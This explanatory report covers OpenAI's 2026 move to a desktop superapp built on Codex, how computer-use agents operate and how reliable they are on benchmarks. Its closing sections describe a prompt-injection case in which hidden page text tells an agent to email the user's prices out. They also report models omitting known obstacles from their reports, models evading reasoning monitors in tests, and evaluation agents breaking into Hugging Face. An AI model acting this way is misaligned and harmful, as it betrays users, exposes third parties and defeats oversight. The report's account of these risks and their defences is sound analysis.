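OpenAI's strongest advantage over its competitors was its consumer business. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in March, and by Similarweb's count its website still received more visits in May than Gemini, Claude and the search chatbot Perplexity combined. ChatGPT's monthly app users were also more likely to open the app on a given day than users of the other three. That habit also helps OpenAI somewhat with business customers, since many employees learned to use AI on ChatGPT.

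Codex was growing fast too. OpenAI reported 2 million weekly users on 31 March, up from 1.6 million earlier in the month. Free users could still try it, but the growth suggests that programmers were willing to consider an alternative to Claude Code.

Anthropic did not have enough compute to meet demand, and Ramp wrote in March that Anthropic was "actively turning away revenue" through limits on every plan. In the following weeks, users complained of outages and worse answers. In its May report, Ramp also warned that Anthropic's income depended on customers using more and more tokens, and that some customers were already struggling with the cost. Uber had used up its AI budget for all of 2026. Switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cost very little, so a business that had moved to Claude could move back.

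Google was a clear second to ChatGPT with consumers. In February, Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that Google's gains could complicate OpenAI's plans for an IPO. Only 4.7% of businesses on Ramp were paying Google for AI that month, but this understates Google's position, because it includes Gemini in the office software that many of them already buy. Wang and colleagues found Gemini strong at large companies in most kinds of work except coding. Anthropic was the more pressing problem in the part of the market that OpenAI chose to concentrate on in March.

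### Did Anthropic cause the shift?

Fidji Simo told staff in March that Anthropic's success should be a wake-up call, and Anthropic's recent gains support her. When Altman declared the code red in December, he was mainly worried about Google, and OpenAI was still winning most first-time business buyers. By the time Simo spoke, Anthropic was winning about 70% of them. OpenAI still had more revenue and, as of February, an 11-point lead in business customers on Ramp, so Simo was reacting to Anthropic's rapid growth rather than its size.

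OpenAI had known about the threat for well over a year before the shift. The Information reported that its leaders were shocked in the fall of 2024 when the company's own tests showed Anthropic ahead in coding. Cursor, which OpenAI had helped to fund, had made Claude its default model in July 2024. By mid-2025 a Menlo survey showed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI with businesses, 32% to 25%, although it covered only 150 people. OpenAI had also declared an earlier code red over Claude. It still launched Sora, Instant Checkout and Atlas in the fall of 2025, so pressure from Anthropic was not enough on its own to make OpenAI narrow its focus.

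By early 2026 OpenAI also had a fast-growing coding agent, a strong new model almost ready, and too few chips for everything it wanted to do. Even without Anthropic, it would have been short of chips, and Sora would have been losing users and money. Shoppers had ignored Instant Checkout for reasons unrelated to Claude.

Anthropic probably had more influence on what OpenAI chose to do instead. It had shown that businesses would pay a lot for agents, first for coding and then for office work, and it was taking customers who might soon be harder to win back. Without that example, OpenAI might have put the freed chips into ChatGPT for consumers, as it had in December. OpenAI would probably still have moved toward coding and business eventually, since Codex was already growing and its users could pay. The evidence suggests that Anthropic sped up the shift and helped set its direction, but probably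 didn't cause it alone.

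## What is the superapp, and what was released?

The superapp is a desktop app that combines ChatGPT, Codex and a web browser. OpenAI announced the plan in March 2026 and released a first version on 9 July as the new ChatGPT desktop app. It built the app on Codex and added ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. A month later it shut down the Atlas browser. Chat, Work and Codex still have separate views in the app, so OpenAI has combined its products less fully than it first planned.

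### Superapps before OpenAI

The best-known superapp is WeChat, a messaging app from the Chinese company Tencent. People use it to talk to friends, pay in shops and open "mini programs", small apps that other companies run inside WeChat. They can order a taxi or a meal from these companies without leaving WeChat. Users stay because their friends and the businesses they need are all there.

OpenAI meant something narrower: in its 31 March statement, it planned to combine only its own products. Other companies' software was mostly a place for OpenAI's agent to work, for example by reading a Slack channel or editing a Google document. The apps OpenAI had allowed into ChatGPT in October 2025 were closer to WeChat's mini programs. Fortune (2026), summarizing a Financial Times report from June, mentions Canva and Booking.com as partners, but the March statement did not include such partners in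 the superapp.

### Why OpenAI wanted one app

In *Has OpenAI Killed Its 'AI Superapp'?*, Bob Evans (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that as models improve, "the limiting factor shifts from intelligence to usability". For example, a model may be able to explain why a department overspent, but that doesn't help an office worker much if she has to work out which app to use, copy the figures into it and copy the answer back into her spreadsheet. A single system that could access her files and programs would do the copying itself.

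OpenAI also made a commercial case for the superapp, calling it a "distribution and deployment strategy" and describing its consumer business as "the front door for enterprise usage". Its argument was that people who used ChatGPT at home would know how to use it at work, and their employers would then buy it.

This does happen. In an article on the plan, a MacStories writer recalls that his old law firm gave up BlackBerrys because employees demanded iPhones, but he considers such cases rare. Ramp's payment records also give reason for doubt, because they show that Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses, even though far fewer consumers used Claude. Familiarity may well have helped OpenAI sell to businesses anyway.

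### How Codex became the base

The fullest account of Codex's development is *How Codex Happened* (October 2026) by Dan Shipper, chief executive of the technology publication Every. *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (机器之心), summarizes it in detail. Shipper interviewed six people who had worked on Codex, including Greg Brockman. He was close to the subject, since Every regularly tests OpenAI's models before release and he used Codex to help produce the article. His sources were looking back on a success, so their account is most convincing where they admit to mistakes.

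Several teams at OpenAI were working on coding agents by late 2024, and the company merged them in stages. Thibault Sottiaux, who later took charge of Codex, had spent most of his career building the software that AI researchers use to run experiments. In December 2024 he started work on an agent to speed up OpenAI's research. His team trained it on the company's code. OpenAI's researchers used it every day, so the team quickly found out what didn't work.

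The team then tried a version that ran in a terminal on the programmer's own computer, dropped it after a month, and spent about seven weeks building Codex Cloud, which OpenAI launched on 16 May 2025. Codex Cloud carried out each task on a separate computer in a data center. It was popular inside OpenAI but not outside. Outside developers had to spend hours recreating their software and settings in the cloud, they could not correct Codex partway through a task, and each follow-up question started a new cloud computer. OpenAI's programmers all used the same standard setup, which hid how much work outside developers had to do. Meanwhile, Claude Code, which Anthropic had released in February, worked directly with the files on a developer's machine.

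Sottiaux took over and moved Codex onto users' computers. His team also rewrote the core of the agent, the part that reads files and runs commands, and separated it from the terminal window. The same core could then run in a code editor, a desktop app, the cloud or ChatGPT. OpenAI already had a working agent that it could give a new interface, which is probably the main technical reason Codex became the base of the superapp.

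A four-person team that included Andrew Ambrosino, a designer and engineer, then built the desktop app. They left out a code editor, so users had to ask the agent to change even a single line of code. Ambrosino reasoned that if people could type code in the app, they would expect everything else an editor offers, and Codex would just be a bad editor. His colleagues complained about having to write a prompt to replace one sentence. But an app in which people describe what they want and check the result can serve accountants as well as programmers, unlike a code editor.

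The story only partly supports OpenAI's claim about usability. Codex Cloud was hard to use, but Alexander Embiricos, then Codex's product lead, concedes that its model wasn't smart enough either. Ambrosino thought the models available in November 2025 were too weak for the desktop app to succeed, however well his team designed it. So weak models were still holding Codex back about four months before OpenAI wrote that usability was becoming the limit.

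By the spring of 2026, people were also using Codex for work other than coding. In May, Every's *OpenAI Flips the Script* (2026) reported that Codex had become Shipper's main work tool and had pulled ahead of Claude Code in functionality, "at least for now". OpenAI said in July that more than a million of Codex's 5 million weekly users were doing work outside software development.

Writing code is useful for office work because a short program can combine 12 spreadsheets or build a set of slides without anyone clicking through menus. Ambrosino said in Big Technology's *OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp* that code was the foundation of both Codex and ChatGPT Work. In an example from TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, the reviewer asked for a presentation in Keynote, Apple's slide program, and ChatGPT seemed to build the slides with its own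 tools and use Keynote only to convert them.

Codex's role was also visible in the finished product. The new ChatGPT app still uses the identifier "com.openai.codex" on Macs. By October, Sottiaux was in charge of ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

### From the March memo to the July release

Soon after Fidji Simo's March memo leaked, Embiricos told Heath that OpenAI wanted to bring the Codex agent to ChatGPT's users without making them choose between modes for different kinds of work.

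In April OpenAI gave the Codex app many of the features the superapp would need. VentureBeat reported that Codex could now operate other programs on the user's computer, preview web pages in its own browser and generate images. The Information wrote on 3 June that OpenAI planned to combine Codex with ChatGPT in the coming weeks. OpenAI had confirmed the plan by 8 June, according to *OpenAI to roll Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas into desktop superapp within weeks* (Chang, 2026). By then it was presenting Codex as a productivity tool for whole companies and adding features for employees who don't program.

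OpenAI released the new desktop app for Mac and Windows on 9 July, along with a new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes ChatGPT Work as an agent that gathers information from a user's apps and files, turns it into documents, spreadsheets, slides or simple websites, and can work for hours. ChatGPT Work was supposed to be a big improvement on the Atlas browser. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that Atlas's agent mode tended to stop after a few minutes in the site's own tests.

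For Codex users, the merger came as an update that turned their Codex app into the ChatGPT app. Their projects were intact, and the app still opened in Codex. Users of the old ChatGPT app, which OpenAI renamed ChatGPT Classic, had to download the new one. The Decoder reported on launch day that the Windows link on the download page still led only to the Codex app.

Ambrosino called the release "the start of the superapp", which was a fair description. The app had the parts OpenAI had promised, but users had to switch between modes. A menu switched between ChatGPT and Codex, and a toggle within ChatGPT switched between Chat and Work. When Big Technology asked why the app couldn't decide for itself what the user needed, Ambrosino said OpenAI often can't tell what people want. He also said that switching between Work and Codex changes how the app looks and feels, but not what it can do.

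### The end of Atlas

OpenAI had planned to merge its Atlas browser into the superapp, but ended up replacing Atlas with the superapp instead. On the day of the release, the company announced that it would retire the browser. Its notice, *Atlas is scheduled to stop working on August 9, 2026*, gave users a month to save what they wanted to keep. Atlas had come out on 21 October 2025, so it lasted less than ten months (Notebookcheck, 2026).

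OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* says that bookmarks, open tabs and browsing history did not transfer automatically, so users had to move this data themselves and sign in to websites again in their new browser. Their ChatGPT conversations were safe because OpenAI stored them separately.

OpenAI replaced Atlas with a browser built into the new desktop app and an updated extension for Google's Chrome. The built-in browser had tabs, downloads and saved passwords from the start, according to *OpenAI bündelt Codex, ChatGPT Work und Browser in einer App* (Chris, 2026), a first look for the German site ifun.de. The extension update let ChatGPT sit in a sidebar next to the page. At the end of August, OpenAI extended this support to Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, though Opera did not get the sidebar chat.

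The extension was also a retreat, because Atlas had competed directly with Chrome. The extension is much easier for people because they can keep the browser they already have, but OpenAI now reaches many of its users through a browser owned by one of its main competitors.

### Preparing a customer meeting

OpenAI's getting-started guide includes a sample slide deck for an account manager at an invented software company. She is about to meet Solara, a customer that pays $2.4 million a year and might buy another product. According to the deck, Solara's staff already use the software heavily, and the obstacle to a sale is its head of security, who wants evidence about how the new product handles data. The recommended plan is to settle that question and propose a small trial.

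To make something similar, the account manager opens the desktop app, selects Work and leaves it set to run on her own computer. She opens the folder with her notes on the customer and describes the slides she wants. The table shows which parts of the app Work might use, based on OpenAI's instructions and default settings where it has published them.

| Step | Part of the app | What it can reach | What she must approve |
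|---|---|---|---|
| Read her notes and draft the slides | Work, on her computer | Files in the folder she opened | Going outside the folder or using the internet |
| Find recent messages about Solara | Slack plugin | Whatever her own Slack account can open | Connecting the account, then any important action |
| Look up how much Solara uses the product | Chrome extension | Sites where she is already signed in | The extension's permissions and access to the site |
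| Read recent news about Solara | Built-in browser | The web | Access according to her browser settings |
| Adjust the slides in Keynote | Computer use | Desktop programs she allows | Use of each program, plus two Mac permissions |
| Email the slides to Solara | Gmail plugin | Her email account | Sending the message |

Work chooses among these parts itself, but she can also select one by typing "@" and its name. A plugin exchanges data directly with another company's service, which is usually faster than reading a screen. The Chrome extension is for pages she can see only when signed in, such as an internal dashboard. Computer use, in which the agent reads the screen, clicks and types, is for programs that have no plugin. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains how to install each one.

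Fireside Alpha's *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch* describes a launch demonstration in which the app turned a folder of documents and three open Chrome tabs into a slide deck in about 90 seconds. However, OpenAI ran the demonstration itself, and the 90 seconds don't include the time a careful person would spend checking the numbers.

#### How approval works

OpenAI's *Permissions* (权限) describes three settings for what ChatGPT can do on the user's own computer. In the standard mode, "Ask for approval", ChatGPT can read and edit files in the open folder and run routine commands, but it must ask before doing more. "Auto-review" keeps the same limits, but an automatic reviewer answers the requests instead of the user. "Full access" removes the limits. OpenAI warns that full access greatly increases the risk of lost or leaked data, and that the automatic reviewer can make mistakes.

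The other setting covers connected services such as Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* release notes list three options for company accounts. The default, "Important actions", lets ChatGPT read from connected apps without asking, but it has to ask before doing anything that has a real effect outside ChatGPT, could expose sensitive information or would be hard to undo. An administrator can choose a stricter option for the whole company or for one app.

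This default is sensible for sending an email, but it lets the agent read widely. If a customer's file in the account manager's folder contains confidential prices, Work can use them in a slide without warning her first, and she has to catch them herself when she reviews the deck. Some organizations have been unwilling to rely on that review. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a guide for the university's staff and students, forbids using Work with Level 1 or Level 2 data, its categories for confidential and internal information.

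TechFinitive found that using ChatGPT could involve many permission prompts. Even after its reviewer had allowed ChatGPT to use any program, ChatGPT still asked before acting in each one, and the Mac then showed its own permission prompt. Ambrosino said OpenAI was trying to keep Work from refusing things that a coding agent would simply do. Frequent permission requests are one drawback of letting Work attempt them.

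### What stayed separate

Codex has its own view in the desktop app, and its history does not appear with ChatGPT's. Chat and Work share a list of recent conversations but have separate usage limits, because Work draws on the same allowance as Codex. They also don't always offer the same models. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, the GPT-6.2 models are available in Work and Codex, while regular Chat keeps its existing choices.

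Work is more limited on phones and on the ChatGPT website, where it runs on OpenAI's computers and can't open files on the user's own machine. These versions are only for people with Plus, Pro or an organization's plan, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work* says that the desktop version is open to everyone. At launch, phone users could not select Codex. OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* explains that they could only follow supported tasks on their desktop computer through a "Remote" tab. Codex Cloud returned in a new form on 29 September, with reusable setups, and people could then start coding tasks from a phone.

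The two versions of Work caused a lot of confusion. At first, tasks started on the web or a phone did not appear in the desktop app. The day after the launch, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation and judged that it failed to make things clear. Zapier, whose software connects other companies' apps, calls the two versions "actually quite different" and repeats Willison's description of the arrangement as "spectacularly unintuitive". OpenAI later made cloud tasks sync between devices, so the account manager can now start research on her phone and finish it at her desk, but tasks that run on her own computer still stay there.

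### Changes up to December

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record a new feature for the app every few days through the autumn. The most useful for office work was probably one from 25 August, which let Work's cloud browser use websites that require a login. The user types the password on the site's own login screen, and the model never sees it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* found that the agent asks permission before using a website unless the user changes the setting, and that important actions need a separate confirmation.

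In late September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that each have a computer in the cloud and keep working on a goal between conversations. It also added Space, where colleagues can edit documents together inside ChatGPT. That month the company also announced it would retire custom GPTs, specialized versions of ChatGPT made by users, and move them to plugins. In October it added a slide editor.

Some of the new features brought ChatGPT closer to WeChat than the March plan had. From September, people could sign in to other companies' products with a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Release notes* describe two more additions from November. With a "business hub", a shop can publish its details and products in ChatGPT and, if it qualifies, create an agent to answer customers' questions. ChatGPT Wallet lets a dot pay for a purchase after the user checks the seller, items and total and confirms with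 a fingerprint or face scan.

OpenAI still had very little of what makes WeChat work. Only Pro subscribers in the United States could use the wallet, and some websites did not let agents make purchases. People also didn't need ChatGPT to reach their friends.

### Five million users and 40 million

Codex grew quickly before the merger. Every's podcast reported that it had more than a million weekly users in February, five times as many as in January. By early June, it had more than 5 million.

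In October, Shipper reported more than 40 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work combined. That is about eight times the June figure for Codex alone, but ChatGPT Work did not exist in June, so the increase doesn't show how much Codex grew. Jiqizhixin's summary doesn't break down the total by product, and it is unclear whether someone who used both counts once or twice.

The merger very likely raised the total. Until July, people had to seek out a coding tool to be counted. After that, they could select Work inside ChatGPT, which had more than 50 million paying subscribers in March, or try it free on a computer. OpenAI's figure for Codex was "more than 5 million" both in early June and on 9 July, so Codex does not seem to have been growing fast enough just before the merger to reach 40 million alone in three months.

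Shipper describes the 40 million figure as covering Codex and Work, so it should exclude people who only chat. If so, OpenAI got tens of millions of people to use an agent at least once in a week, which was one of the main purposes of the superapp. But 40 million was less than a twentieth of the 900 million weekly users ChatGPT had in March, and a weekly count doesn't separate people who tried Work once from people who depend on it.

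### Reviews and objections

Early reviews were mixed. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* described the release as the arrival of the "long-awaited super app". Chris found the new Mac app sluggish and much bigger than the one it replaced, with ordinary chat less prominent than Work and Codex. That is a drawback for the many people who only want to ask questions. They can still use ChatGPT Classic, whose models OpenAI continues to update, but some new agent features appear only in the new app.

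Bob Evans, who writes about business software for the site Cloud Wars, asked in September whether the superapp still existed. Sarah Friar had outlined OpenAI's products in August without using the word, and he guessed that no executive would use it again. He may be right about the name, which OpenAI did not use for the finished product, but the product had been out for almost two months by then. He also thought the March announcement could be read as a threat to companies such as Salesforce and SAP. In the released app, ChatGPT connects to Salesforce, among other services. An agent that operates Salesforce for its users could still make Salesforce's own screens less important, but the account manager's company would still have to pay for Salesforce.

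Anthropic had the idea first and had already combined Claude Code and Cowork in the Claude app. Ambrosino told Big Technology that going first "has its weaknesses sometimes" and that OpenAI had been able to see how such a product should work. This is a reasonable defense of arriving late, but it doesn't give satisfied Claude users a reason to switch.

John Gruber raised a more serious problem on 31 March, before there was anything to review. In Daring Fireball's *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI's 'CEO of Applications'*, he called the superapp a "dumb" idea and linked it to Simo's years running the Facebook app. He argued that Facebook can get worse without losing its users because everyone they know is there, but ChatGPT has no such network effect, so if OpenAI fills it with clutter, "People will just switch."

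Gruber exaggerated when he wrote that Claude was already close to ChatGPT in popularity. Two months later, ChatGPT still had about six times Claude's web traffic, according to Similarweb. But he was right about the network effect, because someone who prepares a customer meeting with ChatGPT Work gains nothing from millions of strangers using it too.

OpenAI has since added features that could make leaving harder. A team that keeps its documents in Space, or has dozens of scheduled tasks running, would have some work to do before moving to Claude. Space also becomes more useful as more colleagues join, a small network effect inside a company. But most of the account manager's material stays in Slack, Gmail and her own folders, where another company's agent could use it just as well, and her finished slides open in PowerPoint. OpenAI also has years of conversations with many of its users, which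 could have been an advantage, but Ambrosino said that Work would not rely heavily on them unless a user asked it to.

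## How do agents that use a computer work, and how reliable are they?

When ChatGPT Work operates a program that has no plugin, it looks at a screenshot, chooses something to click or type, then looks at a new screenshot to see what happened. By late 2026, the best computer-use agents beat the human score on the standard test of desktop skills. They still leave longer office tasks partly undone, and text on a web page can trick them into working against their user.

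### From screenshot to click

Suppose the account manager preparing for the Solara meeting also wants to correct a customer's phone number in an old database program. The agent would go through these steps:

1. Software on her computer takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with her request.
2. The model replies with an action. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, the example is a left click at the coordinates 512 and 742, which mark a point on the screenshot.
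3. The software moves the pointer there and clicks.
4. The software takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which chooses the next action.

The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or needs help. OpenAI gives developers a list of nine actions the model can request. Most are mouse and keyboard actions, such as scrolling, dragging and pressing keys. Another is to wait, in case a page is still loading.

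The model writes requests for actions such as mouse clicks, and ordinary software carries them out, so a developer can make that software refuse certain actions or ask the user first. The model works from screenshots rather than live video, so it can miss an error message that appears and vanishes between two screenshots, or click where a button was a moment ago.

### From Operator to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released its first computer-using agent, Operator, as a research preview on 23 January 2025. Its model combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the company trained the model to use the buttons, menus and text fields that people see. Operator worked only on the web. OpenAI replaced it with ChatGPT agent and shut it down on 31 August 2025, according to *OpenAI Operator*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. The Atlas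 browser's agent mode followed in October.

These were separate products or modes, but in 2026 OpenAI began training its main models to use computers too, starting with GPT-5.4, which Future Humanism (2026) dates to 5 March. In April, Codex gained the ability to operate other programs. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and promoted it as the best computer-use model in the world. Fortune reported that Greg Brockman told reporters it could get through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed".

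The newest models are GPT-6.2 Astra, for demanding work, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI released both on 17 November in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

### Using the screen or an API

If the database program has an API, the agent doesn't need the screen. It sends the program a short message with the customer's number and the new phone number, and the program sends back either a confirmation or the reason it couldn't make the change.

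Using an API is usually much cheaper than working through the screen. Suppose the same change takes eight rounds on the screen, each screenshot amounts to 1,500 tokens, and the model rereads all the earlier screenshots every time. It would read 54,000 tokens, which costs about 43 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $8 per million. Finding and changing the record through an API might take 2,000 tokens, which costs less than two cents. Discounts for input that OpenAI has recently processed would reduce the difference. The API would also be faster, since the agent wouldn't have to stop and check the screen after every click.

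An agent is also less likely to make small mistakes when it uses an API. A program will normally reject a request with a missing field, but an agent working on the screen can click the wrong row and save a number under another customer without anything looking wrong. Mistakes made through an API can be larger, though, because one faulty instruction can change thousands of records before anyone notices.

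But someone has to build the connection, and many programs don't offer one. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) gives third-party dashboards and pages full of forms as examples of useful work without a public API. Franzen (2026) writes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that Astra's main attraction for businesses is that developers don't have to build an integration for every application. For a task that comes up five times a year, an agent that works slowly through the screen is probably cheaper than a week of a programmer's time. Using the screen is also the obvious choice when appearance matters, such as when checking whether a new web page displays properly.

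Agents can also read a web page's text and operate its controls directly, without a screenshot, using tools described in OpenAI's later guide for developers. For public information that agents can get without clicking, the guide recommends an ordinary web search.

### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of finishing a 50-step task without a mistake, and about a 13% chance if the task has 200 steps. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them.

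Checking for mistakes makes an agent much more reliable. It gets a new screenshot after each step, so it can often see that the wrong window has opened and go back. The table is based on the assumptions that the agent notices some share of its mistakes and that a second try at the step also works 99% of the time.

| Mistakes the agent notices | Success over 50 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
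| None | 61% | 13% |
| Half | 78% | 36% |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 80% |

So an agent can gain more from noticing its errors than from making slightly fewer of them. If it halved its error rate to 0.5% but noticed none of its errors, it would still get only 78% of the 50-step tasks right.

Agents must already correct many of their own mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right control in a screenshot of professional software. At that rate, an agent would get through 50 clicks without an error only about 2% of the time. Most clicks in office work are easier than those in the test, but an agent probably still needs to check its work.

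Another approach is to repeat the whole task. If the first attempt succeeds 61% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of two will succeed 85% of the time. Somebody still has to recognize the successful attempt, and the failed one must not have done any damage, so repetition is better suited to writing a draft than to sending an email, which can't be undone.

Repeated attempts at a task are also far from independent, because a model that misunderstands a task once will often misunderstand it again. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it released in July, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If failures were independent, it should have solved 96% within four. The same problem limits an agent's ability to check its own work. If it has misread which customer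 its user meant, it will check the wrong record and find everything in order.

OpenAI is trying to train its models to check their work better. In October it announced a project with the contract-software company Ironclad. *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) lists skills OpenAI wants agents to learn, including verifying that finished work meets the original requirements.

The user usually makes the final check, but has seen few of the steps and depends on the agent's account of them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, an agent that couldn't open one of three sales reports might present a total without mentioning that one was left out.

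### Tests of using a desktop

For most of 2026, the standard test was OSWorld-Verified, which has 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu desktop. The tasks involve files, spreadsheets, creative programs and settings, according to gentic.news. People succeeded at 72.4% of them.

OpenAI's models quickly passed the human score of 72%. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% three months later, according to OpenAI figures that DevStyleR repeats. Operator's model had scored 38.1% on an earlier version of the test. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top system at 90.2% by August 2026. The human score is not a very high bar, since an office worker surely does better than 72% in programs she uses every day.

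With scores this high, the test no longer separates the best models well. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, has longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim or filling out a visa form. In one task, the agent must choose a hotel suite but stop before the page that requires personal details, so it can fail by doing too much.

The table gives OpenAI's published results for the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work without internet access. It also includes results for Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks.

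| Model | OSWorld 2.0 (partial score) | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not published in September | about 64.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | no score listed | 48.7% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is GPT-6 Astra's September score plus the 5.2-point improvement that Rojas reports. OpenAI also said the newer model costs less than a third as much as the older one, which may matter more to a business than the extra points.

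OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on OSWorld 2.0 is uncertain. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, above GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI notes that Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, so that score may come from Anthropic's version of the test. OpenAI's table gives no human score.

A "partial score" gives credit for each part of a task that the agent gets right. This helps measure progress, but an expense claim that is 72.6% complete still can't be reimbursed. Agents finish whole tasks much less often. The best rate in Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* is about 20.6%, for Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Newer models probably do better, but the difference between 20% and 70% shows how much the choice of score matters.

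Brockman's remark about speed needs context, because GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in OpenAI's simulations. That was much faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 75 minutes, but it is still a long wait for a user who isn't doing something else while the agent works.

### Tests of office work

Desktop tests measure whether an agent can operate programs, but employers also care about the quality of its work. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, GPT-5.4 matched or beat human experts 83.0% of the time in March. That result alone doesn't show that models could already do most office jobs.

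The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and got a less impressive result. The 11 tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and the models had to find the relevant background and use tools. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how the staff judged the models by the standard they expect of a human colleague. In October the leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met an average of 65% of the requirements. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate Epoch's work.

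Epoch then tested the newest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met the employee standard. Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and much of Epoch's work is harder to specify than an expense claim. But the human baseline is more meaningful than in most tests, because the people judging the work would otherwise have to do it themselves.

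Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at work. Test designers favor tasks that are easy to grade, and AI companies sometimes train their models for a particular test. Many tests also compare new models with older ones rather than with people.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. GDPx has 206 tasks in fields where Kan and colleagues expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November, despite a poor result in software engineering. The test is a sensible way to compare expensive models, but it reveals little about ordinary administrative work, which many ChatGPT Work users presumably need help with.

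A single success rate also doesn't measure how serious the failures are. An agent that stops and reports that it is stuck has wasted some time, but one that sends a customer the wrong price may cost the business far more money than it saved on the other 99 tasks.

### When a web page gives the orders

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for an AI model in material the model is likely to read. Suppose the account manager asks her agent to summarize recent news about Solara. One of the pages it reads contains a line, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to search the user's email for prices and send them to a certain address. She wouldn't see the line, and a person who did would ignore it, but the agent might follow the instruction.

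This works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as parts of the same input, whereas an ordinary program separates instructions from data much more strictly. Developers can label the source of each part and train the model to obey only the user, but the model still has to interpret everything it reads to do its job.

The danger depends on what else the agent can do. If it can only read public pages, the attacker may get it to write a misleading summary. If it can also read her email and send messages, the attacker may get her company's prices. Keeping her password from the model doesn't prevent this, because she has already signed in to the account the agent is using.

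OpenAI's *Computer use*, its guide for developers, recommends running the agent in an isolated browser or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with no access to the user's other files. It also advises treating page content as untrusted and having a person approve actions with serious effects. These measures limit the damage if the model fails to recognize an attack. They also make the agent less convenient, since it is most useful to the account manager when it can reach her files and accounts.

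In ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI also relies on permission requests, which users can let Auto-review handle. For OpenAI's Astra models, another system checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops activity that looks unauthorized.

OpenAI tested models on computer tasks chosen as likely to provoke bad behavior. Without extra protections, GPT-6 Astra caused a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. These rates cover unintended harm in general, not successful prompt injection specifically, and they should be lower on ordinary tasks.

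Auto-review lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's mistake rate from 22.0% to 4.3%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%. Astra makes fewer mistakes to begin with, and auto-review seems to miss most of them. More than 40 million people use Codex and ChatGPT Work each week, so even one serious failure per million tasks would mean dozens a week.

OpenAI warns that its monitoring sometimes interrupts legitimate work and "cannot replace alignment", meaning a model that stays within its instructions without being monitored. The company also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring in some tests.

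### The Hugging Face break-in

Agents can also exceed their instructions without an attacker manipulating them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These were test agents, not the consumer product. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

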